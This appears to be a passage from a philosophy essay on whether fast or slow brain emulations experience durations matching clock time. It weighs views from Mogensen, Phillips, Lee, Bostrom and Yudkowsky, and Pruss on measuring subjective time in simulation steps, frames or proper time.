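But the case also damages Phillips's argument from introspection. If someone asked the emulation whether hearing the first note took longer than hearing the last, it would confidently say no, and reflection wouldn't correct the mistake. The emulation would be alienated from its own experience, the same consequence Phillips objected to in his critics' view. He could answer that how long an experience lasts by the clock isn't part of what the experience is like. But then he could no longer use introspection as evidence of how long experiences last by the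 clock.

Chalmers's account gives different results because what an experience represents depends on the emulation's history. If an emulation has always run at a speed factor of 1,000, a note lasting a millisecond of clock time normally causes it to hear a note as "one second" long. The experience then represents a millisecond and lasts a millisecond, so even the absolute-duration version holds. If the speed factor suddenly drops to 1, the same kind of experience takes a full second. Chalmers accepts that people could have temporary illusions about size, for instance just after their bodies and surroundings had doubled in size. By the same reasoning, the emulation would experience notes as a thousand times shorter than they were, and the absolute-duration version would fail, until the new speed became normal. If the speed had always varied at random, no particular clock duration would normally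 cause any given experience, and the emulation's experiences might not represent clock durations at all.

### Rerunning the notes out of order

Changing the speed cannot produce a counterexample to the order version, because the computer needs the result of each step to calculate the next. An emulation would need stored states to hear the notes out of order. Suppose the computer runs the tune normally and saves the complete state of the brain and its surroundings at the start of each note. Later it loads the state from the start of D and calculates the next 1,000 steps. Then it loads the state from the start of C and calculates 500 steps, and then it does the same for E.

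When the rerun begins with D, the simulated brain already contains traces of C, because the saved state includes them. The emulation goes through the same thousand steps as it did the first time. If those steps are enough to determine what it experiences, D seems to the emulation to follow C. But on the rerun it hears D before C, so the order version fails. Both duration versions still hold, since hearing each note takes the right amount of time.

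A defender of the order version might point out that the emulation did hear C before D on the original run. Hearing C also influenced the rerun of D through the saved state, as Hugh Mellor's argument about perceived order requires. But this reply works only if there was an original run. In principle, a programmer could reach the same starting state by chance, as in Bertrand Russell's five-minute-old world. The emulation would then hear D as following a note that nobody had heard.

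A better reply for an extensional theorist is that the rerun contains no process in which hearing the end of C leads into hearing the start of D, because the computer loads D from storage and runs C only later. On this view, the emulation hears D by itself, although if asked it would say that another note had just finished. The rerun therefore includes no experience of succession, so it is not a counterexample to the order version.

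This reply is consistent, but it implies that the emulation's experience at the start of D differs between the two runs even though every step of the processing is the same. Phillips already accepts something similar about the taps on the forearm. Lee would say that the brain's combined trace of C and D is enough for an experience of D following C, no matter when the computer produces that trace. The rerun therefore refutes the order version only if Lee's view of experience, or one like it, is correct.

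The result also depends on the computer calculating each segment afresh. If it only copied the 2,000 stored states into memory one after another, no state would produce the next. This would be more like showing a film of the emulation's brain than running the emulation, and we would have more reason to doubt that anyone experienced the tune at all.

### A fast emulation in the real world

In the cases so far, the computer simulates the surroundings at the same speed as the brain. If an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 instead listens to the real world through a microphone, a tone that lasts one second by the clock spans 1,000 simulated seconds, or almost 17 minutes. The emulation could think roughly 4,000 words before the tone ended.

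Phillips compares the way time seems to slow in an accident to Alice's shrinking in Wonderland. If people perceive size in relation to their own bodies, the table in front of her will look vast. A fast emulation in the real world is like Alice, because it has changed and its surroundings have not. In simulated surroundings it is more like Fast Oscar, because its surroundings have changed with it. Phillips's account therefore predicts that the emulation's experience will be ordinary in simulated surroundings but extraordinary in the real world.

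The relative-duration version holds in both settings, as long as the speed stays constant. In the real world, the tone seems to last as long as 4,000 words of thought, and hearing the tone and thinking the words both take one second. The absolute-duration version fails by a factor of 1,000 in both settings. In simulated surroundings, a note seems to last one second, but hearing it takes a millisecond. In the real world, the tone seems to last 1,000 seconds, but hearing it takes one second.

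The real tone may not seem to last any particular time, however, because the emulation might be unable to perceive it as a tone. If the tone has a pitch of 440 cycles a second, each cycle lasts more than two simulated seconds, which is much too slow for a human listener to hear as a pitch. Engineers would have to raise the pitch to make it audible. Even then, 17 minutes is far longer than a person can take in as a single experience, so the emulation would have to rely on memory to tell how long the tone had lasted.

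The same applies to motion. The second hand of a real clock would turn through 0.006 degrees in each simulated second, which is slower than an hour hand moves for us. The emulation could find out that the hand had moved, but it couldn't see it moving. Very fast events would become visible. According to Mogensen, people stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, a small bird called the pied flycatcher at 146, and honeybees, dragonflies and flies at between 200 and 350. With a fast enough camera, an emulation of a human brain at a speed factor of 1,000 could see flicker at up to about 60,000 flashes a second.

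A slow emulation has the opposite problem. At a speed factor of 1/100, a real performance of the three-note tune would take two seconds by the clock but only 20 simulated milliseconds. D would start five simulated milliseconds after C. Even practised human observers can't reliably tell the order of events this close together, so the emulation would probably hear a single brief sound. It would then experience no order, and the order version would hold only trivially.

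Nobody knows how fast an emulation of a human brain could run. The fastest projections come from comparing electronic parts with neurons. Mogensen cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson (2016) that circuit boards can send signals millions of times faster than neurons do and change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react. Mogensen concludes that an emulation could conceivably experience many lifetimes in a few hours. That would require a speed factor of about a million, at which 80 simulated years take about 42 minutes.

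These figures compare individual parts, and a whole emulation could be much slower. A computer may need a great many operations to simulate one neuron for one step, and if the hardware is too slow for the model, the speed factor will be below 1. Distance also limits speed. At a speed factor of a million, each one-millisecond step takes a nanosecond, in which light travels about 30 centimetres. A signal couldn't cross a larger machine within one step, so distant parts of the simulated brain would have to exchange information less often. The absolute-duration version fails in the same way at any constant speed factor other than 1, so the philosophical problem doesn't depend on reaching a million.

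### Whose clock?

All these durations are times on a clock that travels with the subject. Physicists call this proper time, and the principle has to use it because of relativity. Chalmers imagines Lorentz Earth, an exact duplicate of our planet that moves past us at about 0.87 times the speed of light. By our measure, everything on it is half as long in the direction of travel, so what its inhabitants call a square is a rectangle to us. But our squares are rectangles by their measure too. Chalmers concludes that it would be arbitrary to say that only one planet's inhabitants see shapes correctly.

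The same argument applies to duration. If Lorentz Earth moves past us at 0.87 times the speed of light, processes there take about twice as long by our clocks. When someone there hears a one-second note, the note and the hearing both take about two seconds by our clocks. By the clocks on Lorentz Earth, our one-second notes and our hearings of them also take about two seconds. The absolute-duration version therefore fails for listeners on either planet if we can time them with the other planet's clock. By a clock that travels with the listener, each hearing lasts one second.

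In a working-paper version of the same article, Mogensen considers the worry that pains have no objective duration if relativity is true, because observers in relative motion can disagree about the time between two events. Measuring a pain in proper time, the time that passes on a clock beside the sufferer, answers this worry, because all observers agree on that time even if they measure different durations on their own clocks.

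Travelling fast is therefore different from running slowly, even if the two look the same from Earth. Suppose one emulation runs at a speed factor of 1 on a spaceship moving at 0.87 times the speed of light, while another runs at a speed factor of 1/2 on Earth. Each completes about one simulated year in two years of Earth time. The emulation on the spaceship hears a one-second note in one second by the ship's clock, so the absolute-duration version holds for it. That version fails for the emulation on Earth, which takes two seconds to hear the note by the clock beside its computer.

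If parts of an emulation ran on satellites and parts on the ground, it would have no single proper time, because clocks in those places run at slightly different rates. The difference is less than one part in a billion, so it wouldn't noticeably affect how long any experience lasted. It also wouldn't change the order of the steps, because each step depends on the one before, and all observers agree that a cause comes before its effect.

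A simulated watch on the emulation's wrist travels with it in a sense, but the watch counts steps rather than measuring proper time. It advances by a thousandth of a second at each step, so by that watch D lasts one second and hearing D takes one second at every speed, even when the technician stops the computer for an hour. Chalmers suggests that in a simulated world like that of *The Matrix*, people's experiences of space represent properties of the computation. If experiences of time work in the same way, a note that seems to last one second is a note of 1,000 steps. Hearing it also takes 1,000 steps, so the two would match at any speed, but no longer in clock time as such.

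## Is giving up the principle the price of counting subjective time in steps?

Suppose a court sentences an emulation to four years in prison. Four years by the clock might be many thousands of years for a fast prisoner, while four years as the prisoner experiences them might pass in a couple of days. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask which the court should choose. They also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve the pain of a fast artificial mind than that of a human. They propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: when the duration of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They acknowledge that they do not argue for it. The passage was public by October 2011, when Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quoted it to open a forum discussion.

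The principle is about what matters, but it assumes that an experience has a subjective duration distinct from its clock duration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. It watches through a camera as someone drops a coffee mug, and it can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while the mug falls.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of how fast time passes. Cocaine may make someone's thoughts race, but they doubt that it much changes the speed of the brain's basic computations. They think the user has more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each. By this standard, the falling rock climber lived through one second of subjective time, however fast she thought and however long the fall seemed. They don't mention simulation steps, but if basic computation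 sets subjective time, the obvious way to measure it in an emulation is to count steps.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to the value of a longer life in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a draft of a chapter that appeared in 2021. They expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people. If such a mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, they say, then subjective time, not "wall-clock time", seems the right measure of the well-being it gains from living longer. It could also get more life for its money by buying faster hardware. The only support they cite for using subjective time as the measure is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter.

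### Simone's life at many speeds

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), Mogensen examines possible arguments for the measure. In one thought experiment, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from her birth to her death, and engineers use the recordings to simulate her life many times on a computer. Every run carries out the same computations, and Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that each one produces a new person with exactly Simone's experiences. One run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Many people judge that the pleasures and pains contribute as much to how well the life goes in the fast run as in the slow one. If that is right, clock duration can't be what matters, and subjective duration seems the best replacement.

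Simone's case can't serve as evidence against the absolute-duration version of inheritance, because it assumes that the runs contain the same experiences. If Simone lived to eighty and once heard a note as lasting one second, the experience of that note takes less than two millionths of a second on the fastest run. Someone who accepts the absolute-duration version, and thinks that experience presents seconds, should therefore deny that the runs contain the same experiences.

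One argument that the lives are equally good is that nobody living them could tell them apart, and that experiences nobody can tell apart contribute equally to a life. Mogensen asks what it means for experiences that go on for a while to be indistinguishable. Someone in the last minute of a six-minute pain might be unable to distinguish it from a one-minute pain with false memories of five earlier minutes, but the six-minute pain is clearly worse. Two experiences therefore have to match throughout to count as indistinguishable, so we need a rule for pairing their moments.

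The lives don't match if we pair their moments by the clock, because half an hour into the fastest run the simulated person is well into adulthood, while Simone half an hour after her birth is a newborn. They do match if we pair moments by subjective time, but Mogensen objects that this assumes that subjective time matters instead of supporting that claim. A more neutral rule would require only that there is some one-to-one pairing of the moments in which the subject could not tell the members of any pair apart.

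Mogensen rejects this rule with an example adapted from Lee. A mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. We can pair the moment t seconds into the shorter pain with the moment 2t seconds into the longer one, so that 0.25 seconds is matched with 0.5. Every moment of each pain then has exactly one partner, and the two moments in each pair feel the same. The rule implies that the mind couldn't tell the pains apart and that they are equally bad, but surely the two-second pain is worse.

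The example refutes the rule but not the step-indexed view. If a computer produces both pains at 1,000 steps a second, the longer pain takes 2,000 steps and the shorter one 1,000, so anyone who counts steps agrees that the longer one is worse. If the longer pain is instead the shorter one run at half speed, both take 1,000 steps, and the dispute is about whether the slower one is worse.

The function also depends on time being continuous, since a continuous second has as many moments as two. But nobody can pair 1,000 steps one to one with 2,000. Mogensen's example therefore doesn't refute a rule that matches experiences step by step, though people who accept that rule still need to explain why we should match steps and not clock times.

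Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, uses three lives to show how hard it is to satisfy everyone's intuitions. Alice, Bob and Chuck all come into existence at one o'clock. Alice lives for an hour and feels a constant pleasure. Bob lives for two hours and has Alice's hour of experience twice in a row. Chuck lives for one hour and has Bob's experiences at double speed. Bob's and Chuck's lives seem equally pleasant, because their streams of experience are the same. Alice's and Chuck's lives also seem equally pleasant, because they feel the same pleasure at every moment of the same hour. Together, these judgments imply that Alice's life is as pleasant as Bob's, although Bob had the pleasant hour twice.

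Pruss concludes that pleasure comes in a finite number of discrete pieces, so Chuck could get twice as many in the hour as Alice. A person who measures pleasure by the clock would instead deny that Bob's life and Chuck's are equally pleasant, and a person who counts steps would deny that Alice's and Chuck's are. Each denial conflicts with a strong intuition, so the case favors neither side.

### What a model without a clock leaves out

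The other argument for equal value starts from computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, consists of rules that turn one arrangement of symbols into the next. The model specifies the sequence of arrangements but not how long each one lasts. If a mind is essentially such a computation, it may seem that clock time can't affect the mind or the value of its experiences.

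Mogensen replies that this mistakes a familiar limitation of the model for a discovery about minds. In 1995 Tim van Gelder and Robert Port used the same limitation to argue against computational theories of the mind. They argued that thinking happens in real time and that an adequate theory must describe its timing. Defenders of computational theories answered that they could add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. Both sides accepted that the model alone leaves out timing. This omission doesn't show that timing is absent from the mind.

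Inheritance plays only a small part in Mogensen's reply, which would hold even if every version of the principle were false. On Phillips's view, the timing of an experience helps determine what it presents, so a model without timing would omit something essential to the experience's content. Mogensen calls this view controversial and says we needn't accept it to see that experience unfolds in time and that a model without time is incomplete.

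In a forum exchange about the paper, a commenter, Michael, tried to save the argument by removing computation from it. He described two identical brains in which the same physical events occur, but twice as fast in one as in the other. Michael thought that any plausible theory should assign both brains the same pleasure and pain, whatever it says about computation. Mogensen answered that the objection applies to every model that leaves time out, but that it shows only that one argument is bad, not that its conclusion is false. Michael then asked what observation about consciousness a timeless model fails to explain. Mogensen said it was just the fact that experience unfolds in time, and granted that we might doubt whether this matters ethically.

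Neither of them makes much progress on this question. The rules of long division don't specify how fast a person writes, and the answer is the same at any speed, so a model can leave out time and still include everything that affects the result. But we can't tell from the model whether the value of a pain is independent of speed, like the answer, or depends on it, like the time someone spends working the answer out.

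Another commenter questioned whether changing the clock speed changes the length of an experience. Replying to Mogensen's summary of the paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, the commenter pointed out that a slower processor clock lengthens the wait between bursts of signals inside a chip without slowing the signals themselves, and thought this wait mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, two copies of Simone on identical chips with different clock speeds have experiences that take up the same amount of clock time, and even someone who measures pain by the clock can agree that their lives are equally good. But counting only the bursts would create the same difficulties about idle time that arise for a paused emulation. It also wouldn't help if the engineers moved Simone to chips in which the signals themselves travelled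 faster.

Mogensen doesn't claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure, and gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. In the summary, Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way at roughly 10 to 30 per cent, while the researcher Jason Schukraft estimates it at 70 per cent. Mogensen recommends giving fast digital minds much less weight than their speed might suggest.

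### How much of the principle has to go

The step-indexed view is about how much time a mind lives through, while the inheritance principle is about how experiences present events. They conflict only if we add that experiences present absolute durations and that a fast run presents the same durations as a slow run. The absolute-duration version of the principle must then be false, because the four claims about emulations are incompatible. The other versions can still hold at any constant speed, so we need not give them up for Simone's copies, each of which runs at its own steady speed.

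If a run changes speed in the middle of a tune, someone who counts subjective time in steps and takes the case at face value must also give up the relative-duration version of the principle, at least for comparisons between notes.

The order version alone could handle every change of speed, but it is then hard to explain why experience should match its objects in order and not in length. Phillips's argument from introspection applies equally to both, since people answer the questions about the traffic light and the two knocks with equal confidence. If an emulation can be wrong about whether one experience lasted longer than another, its confidence about their order is also weaker evidence of what that order was.

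Mellor's causal argument fits this position better because it applies only to order, and each step of an emulation depends on the one before. But the objection that a device could get the order from time-stamped records is especially strong for computed minds.

Phillips's appeal to relative durations has no drawback when a mind runs at a constant speed, and it lets him agree that all of Simone's copies hear the same tune in the same way. When the speed changes, he must give up comparisons between notes heard at different speeds.

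The step-indexed view needs an amount of time for a whole life, though, and relative durations don't provide one. The note D lasts as long as four words of silent thought on every run, but to get an amount we would have to add up the thoughts. Mogensen finds it implausible that a pain becomes worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to outside events, even if faster thinking could make the pain worse indirectly, for instance by changing how intense it feels. This objection applies to an emulation that listens to the real world. In simulated surroundings, thoughts and events speed up together, so neither Phillips's account nor Mogensen's objection gives any reason to rank one run above another.

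Someone could instead keep the principle but time experiences by an inner measure rather than a clock. Steps are a good candidate, because we can count them without asking how long anything seemed to last. If each step simulates a millisecond, the inner length of hearing D is 1,000 milliseconds at every speed, which is how long the note seems to last. The principle then no longer concerns clock time, but it still isn't true by definition, and we can check it against illusions.

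It does badly on that test. Suppose an emulation takes part in the oddball experiment and responds as people do. If the experience of each circle lasts as long as the circle, the emulation takes 800 steps to see the red one and 1,050 to see a black one, though the two circles seem to last equally long. A defender could say that the experiences begin or end at different times from the circles, but Phillips already says that about clock time. Counting steps protects the principle only from changes of speed. At a constant speed, clock time and simulated time stay in the same proportion, so every human illusion that is a problem for the relative-duration version measured by the clock is also a problem for it measured in steps.

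Lee rejects inheritance outright. On the atomic view, an experience could present a whole second and last a microsecond, so fast emulations pose no special problem. But Lee still faces a difficulty that already arises in the human case. If the duration of an experience doesn't help to explain the duration it presents, then traces in the brain must explain it alone, and we need an account of how they do so.

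The step-indexed view requires giving up one version of the inheritance principle, but giving up the whole principle wouldn't establish the view, because one can reject both, as Lee does. Lee denies that a long stretch of experience has any intrinsic length, whether in an emulation or in people like Quickly and Slowly. If Lee is right, two of Simone's copies could have perfectly matching series of atoms without sharing any intrinsic amount of felt time. To get from Lee's position to the step-indexed view, someone would have to add that more processing means more experience, and none of the arguments against inheritance supports that.

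### Might the experience depend on the speed?

One can also keep the absolute-duration version by denying that fast and slow runs contain the same experiences. In the mildest form of this denial, from Peacocke and Chalmers, two experiences can feel alike while representing different lengths of clock time. This preserves inheritance for an emulation that has always run at one speed, but it helps little in determining how much a mind undergoes, since the feeling is the same either way.

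A stronger denial would make consciousness itself depend on real time. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for a view of this kind in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a January 2026 essay which holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, Seth says that brains exist in physical time, but that in computation "only sequence matters", so a million years could pass between two states without changing the algorithm.

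*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a similar view held by Dean Buonomano, whose theory of how the brain times short tones Viera relies on. Buonomano thinks that consciousness, like life, is a process in continuous time. He doubts that digital computers could support the feeling that time flows, because they work in discrete simulated time and can be paused without affecting the computation. He leaves open the possibility that machines built on continuous dynamics could support it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a related proposal by Milinkovic and Aru, who contrast the clocked, discrete operations of a digital computer with the continuous flow of ions and electric fields in the brain.

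*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) accepts that brains are continuous and digital computers are not, but points out that this doesn't show that the difference matters for consciousness. A digital simulation of a chaotic system will diverge from the original in detail but keep the same long-run statistics, and consciousness might depend on those statistics.

Even if Buonomano is right, his objection doesn't save the absolute-duration version. It rules out every digital emulation, including one that runs at the same speed as a living brain. However, a continuous machine that went through the same changes as a brain, but a thousand times faster, would meet his requirement for consciousness. We would still have to ask whether its experience of a one-second note lasts a second.

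A theory on which speed itself matters has to treat timing as part of what a process is. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports an argument by O'Ritchie and Klein that correct timing is part of the task in real-time computing. A pacemaker that sends the right pulse a minute late, for example, has not done its job. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a computation is the same in any medium and at any speed, though the paper presents it as enriching computational theories of consciousness rather than rejecting them. A sped-up emulation could still meet the timing requirement if its surroundings were simulated, because everything it has to respond to would speed up with it. Its timing would be wrong only if it were connected to the real world.

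The same paper repeats a question from Derek Shiller that is awkward for anyone who thinks timing is irrelevant. If a computer took a thousand years over each step, would its experiences come and go once every thousand years? As with the paused emulation, someone who counts steps can say that no subjective time passes between them, but can't tell from the count whether the mind is conscious during the gap.

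There is also a direct argument that experience must speed up and slow down with the processing. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen, asks us to imagine talking with a simulated person while someone slows the simulation down. If the person's experience didn't slow down too, they would experience the conversation before it happened. If the simulation sped up and the experience didn't, their experience would fall behind the conversation. This is a good reason to think that the experience of a note takes less clock time on a faster run. It doesn't show that the experience presents the same duration, or how much experience there is. The thesis defends subjective time as a measure of well-being on separate grounds, based on how much happens to a given subject rather than how much value a stretch of clock time contains.

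### How long is a step?

Suppose the programmers halve the emulation's time step, from one millisecond to half a millisecond, to make it more accurate. Hearing D now takes 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. If experienced time were simply the number of steps, the note would last twice as long for the emulation, even though its simulated neurons fire in the same pattern and it would say the same things about the tune. Programmers could also use long steps while the brain is quiet and short ones while it is busy, so that two consecutive simulated seconds contained very different numbers of steps. Nothing suggests that either choice would stretch or shrink experience.

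The natural fix is to multiply the number of steps by the time each one simulates. Then 1,000 steps of one millisecond and 2,000 steps of half a millisecond both amount to one second. But this measures the emulation's time by how long the same activity would have taken in the biological brain it copies, running at its ordinary speed, and no longer by the emulation's computation alone.

That works well for Simone's copies, which all simulate the same human brain, but less well for comparing different kinds of minds. A simulated second of a hummingbird's brain contains the activity that brain normally produces in a second, and we can't assume that this is as much experience as a human has in a second.

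A computed mind that copies no brain has no original speed. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes how a large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token comes from a separate computation, and the computer can pause for any length of time between tokens, between turns of a conversation or, in principle, halfway through computing a token. If such a system had experiences, we could count its subjective time in turns, tokens or smaller operations, and the totals would differ enormously.

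Shanahan doesn't propose any of these counts. He considers two images of consciousness in time that derive from William James: a glow-worm's spark, which lights only the point it is on, and a saddle-back, which has some breadth. He warns against treating them as rival hypotheses about such a system, as if further research could decide between them. If he is right, it is at least as doubtful that we could discover the right unit of the system's felt time.

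Physical time doesn't provide a unit either. Even if time comes in smallest possible moments, a slow run would occupy more of them than a fast one. Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, notices that this makes it harder to hold that slowing down leaves pleasure unchanged. If someone's brain and computer game both run at half speed, ten minutes of play contain twice as many pleasant moments as the same play would in five minutes at full speed. Mogensen made a similar point to Vasco, a forum reader who had suggested that experience divides into moments of physical time. The same computation could take more or fewer of those moments, so they are not its steps.

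Pruss suggests counting ticks of a clock inside the brain. Some chips mark each step by a change from high voltage to low, and in Pruss's toy model a pleasure consists of such a change together with some further state of the system. Each change takes longer in a slower system, but the number of changes stays the same, and so does the amount of pleasure. Pruss accepts that on this model nobody feels pleasure at an instant, because a change takes time. Experience is similar on Phillips's extensional view, where the basic facts are about whole stretches of time.

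A clock of this kind would solve the problem of the halved step if it belonged to the simulated brain rather than the computer. The brain's alpha rhythm, for example, has 8 to 12 cycles a second. An accurate emulation would go through about ten of these cycles while it heard D, whatever its speed or step size. But the brain has many rhythms, and we would need a reason to think that one of them marks units of experience.

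### Counting frames instead of steps

Some philosophers think experience itself provides the units of subjective time. In the nineteenth century, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that consciousness is a series of separate frames and that we measure time by how quickly they follow each other. Carla Merino-Rajme defended a modern version of this theory in 2014. As Mogensen describes it, experience comes in quanta, each presenting a brief, unified scene. Whatever a quantum presents seems to take one subjective unit of time, so an event that fills more quanta seems longer.

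There is some evidence for this kind of counting. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues reported in 2020 that speeding up or slowing down people's alpha rhythms with a weak alternating current lengthened or shortened the durations they judged. The 450-millisecond windows found by Herzog and colleagues are less suitable as units, because a one-second note would fill only about two of them, and people can compare durations much more finely than that.

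Frames are a better choice than steps because a frame is supposed to be a piece of experience, while a step is only part of the machinery that produces it. Every accurate run of Simone's life would contain the same number of frames. But on Merino-Rajme's theory, the relative-duration version of inheritance can fail even in ordinary brains. If a one-second tone fills ten frames on one occasion and twelve on another, it should seem a fifth longer the second time, although hearing it takes a second both times.

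Mogensen finds the theory attractive as an account of felt duration but asks why a pain should be worse for filling more frames. One possible answer is that the frame is the unit in which pain comes. Mogensen replies that a mind without frames seems possible, and that its pains would still be worse the longer they lasted. If we counted each unbroken stretch of such a mind's consciousness as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Saying that it has infinitely many frames, or none that we could count, would not explain why longer pain is worse either.

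A faster frame rate might make a pain worse by capturing more of its ups and downs. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and the intensity alternates between 2 and 8. Someone who feels each change suffers an average badness of 34, while someone whose longer frames blur the changes into a steady 5 suffers a badness of 25. Mogensen points out that this argument depends on the unproven assumption that longer frames average the intensity, and that it doesn't apply to a constant pain.

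Another possibility is that consciousness has tiny gaps. Suppose that each frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and that a gap of y milliseconds without any experience follows it. If frames come more often but each still lasts x milliseconds, the gaps shrink and more of each second contains pain. At the normal rate, pain fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. The most it can fill is all of it, so the pain can become worse by a factor of at most

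(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

With frames of 40 milliseconds and gaps of 10, pain normally fills four-fifths of the time, so it can become at most 1.25 times worse in this way. Making it a thousand times worse would require a gap of almost 40 seconds after each 40-millisecond frame.

An emulation run faster wouldn't gain even the 25 per cent. A speed factor of 1,000 shortens both the frames and the gaps, to 0.04 and 0.01 milliseconds, so pain still fills four-fifths of the time. Mogensen sees no reason to assume that frames stay the same length when people's sense of time changes, and even less reason to assume that they are the same length across species. The explanation also still measures pain by the clock, because it counts things as worse when pain fills more clock time.

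Michael objected that the limit depends on frames having some length. If each frame were instantaneous, with a gap before the next, we would have to count frames instead of adding up their durations, and doubling their number would double the pain, with no upper limit. Mogensen found this interesting and compared it with puzzles about events that have zero probability but can still happen. Instantaneous frames would give the step-indexed view the unlimited gains from speed that Shulman and Bostrom expect. But the frames a note filled would take up no clock time, however many there were, so the absolute-duration version would fail even for a living brain unless its defenders counted the gaps as part of the experience.
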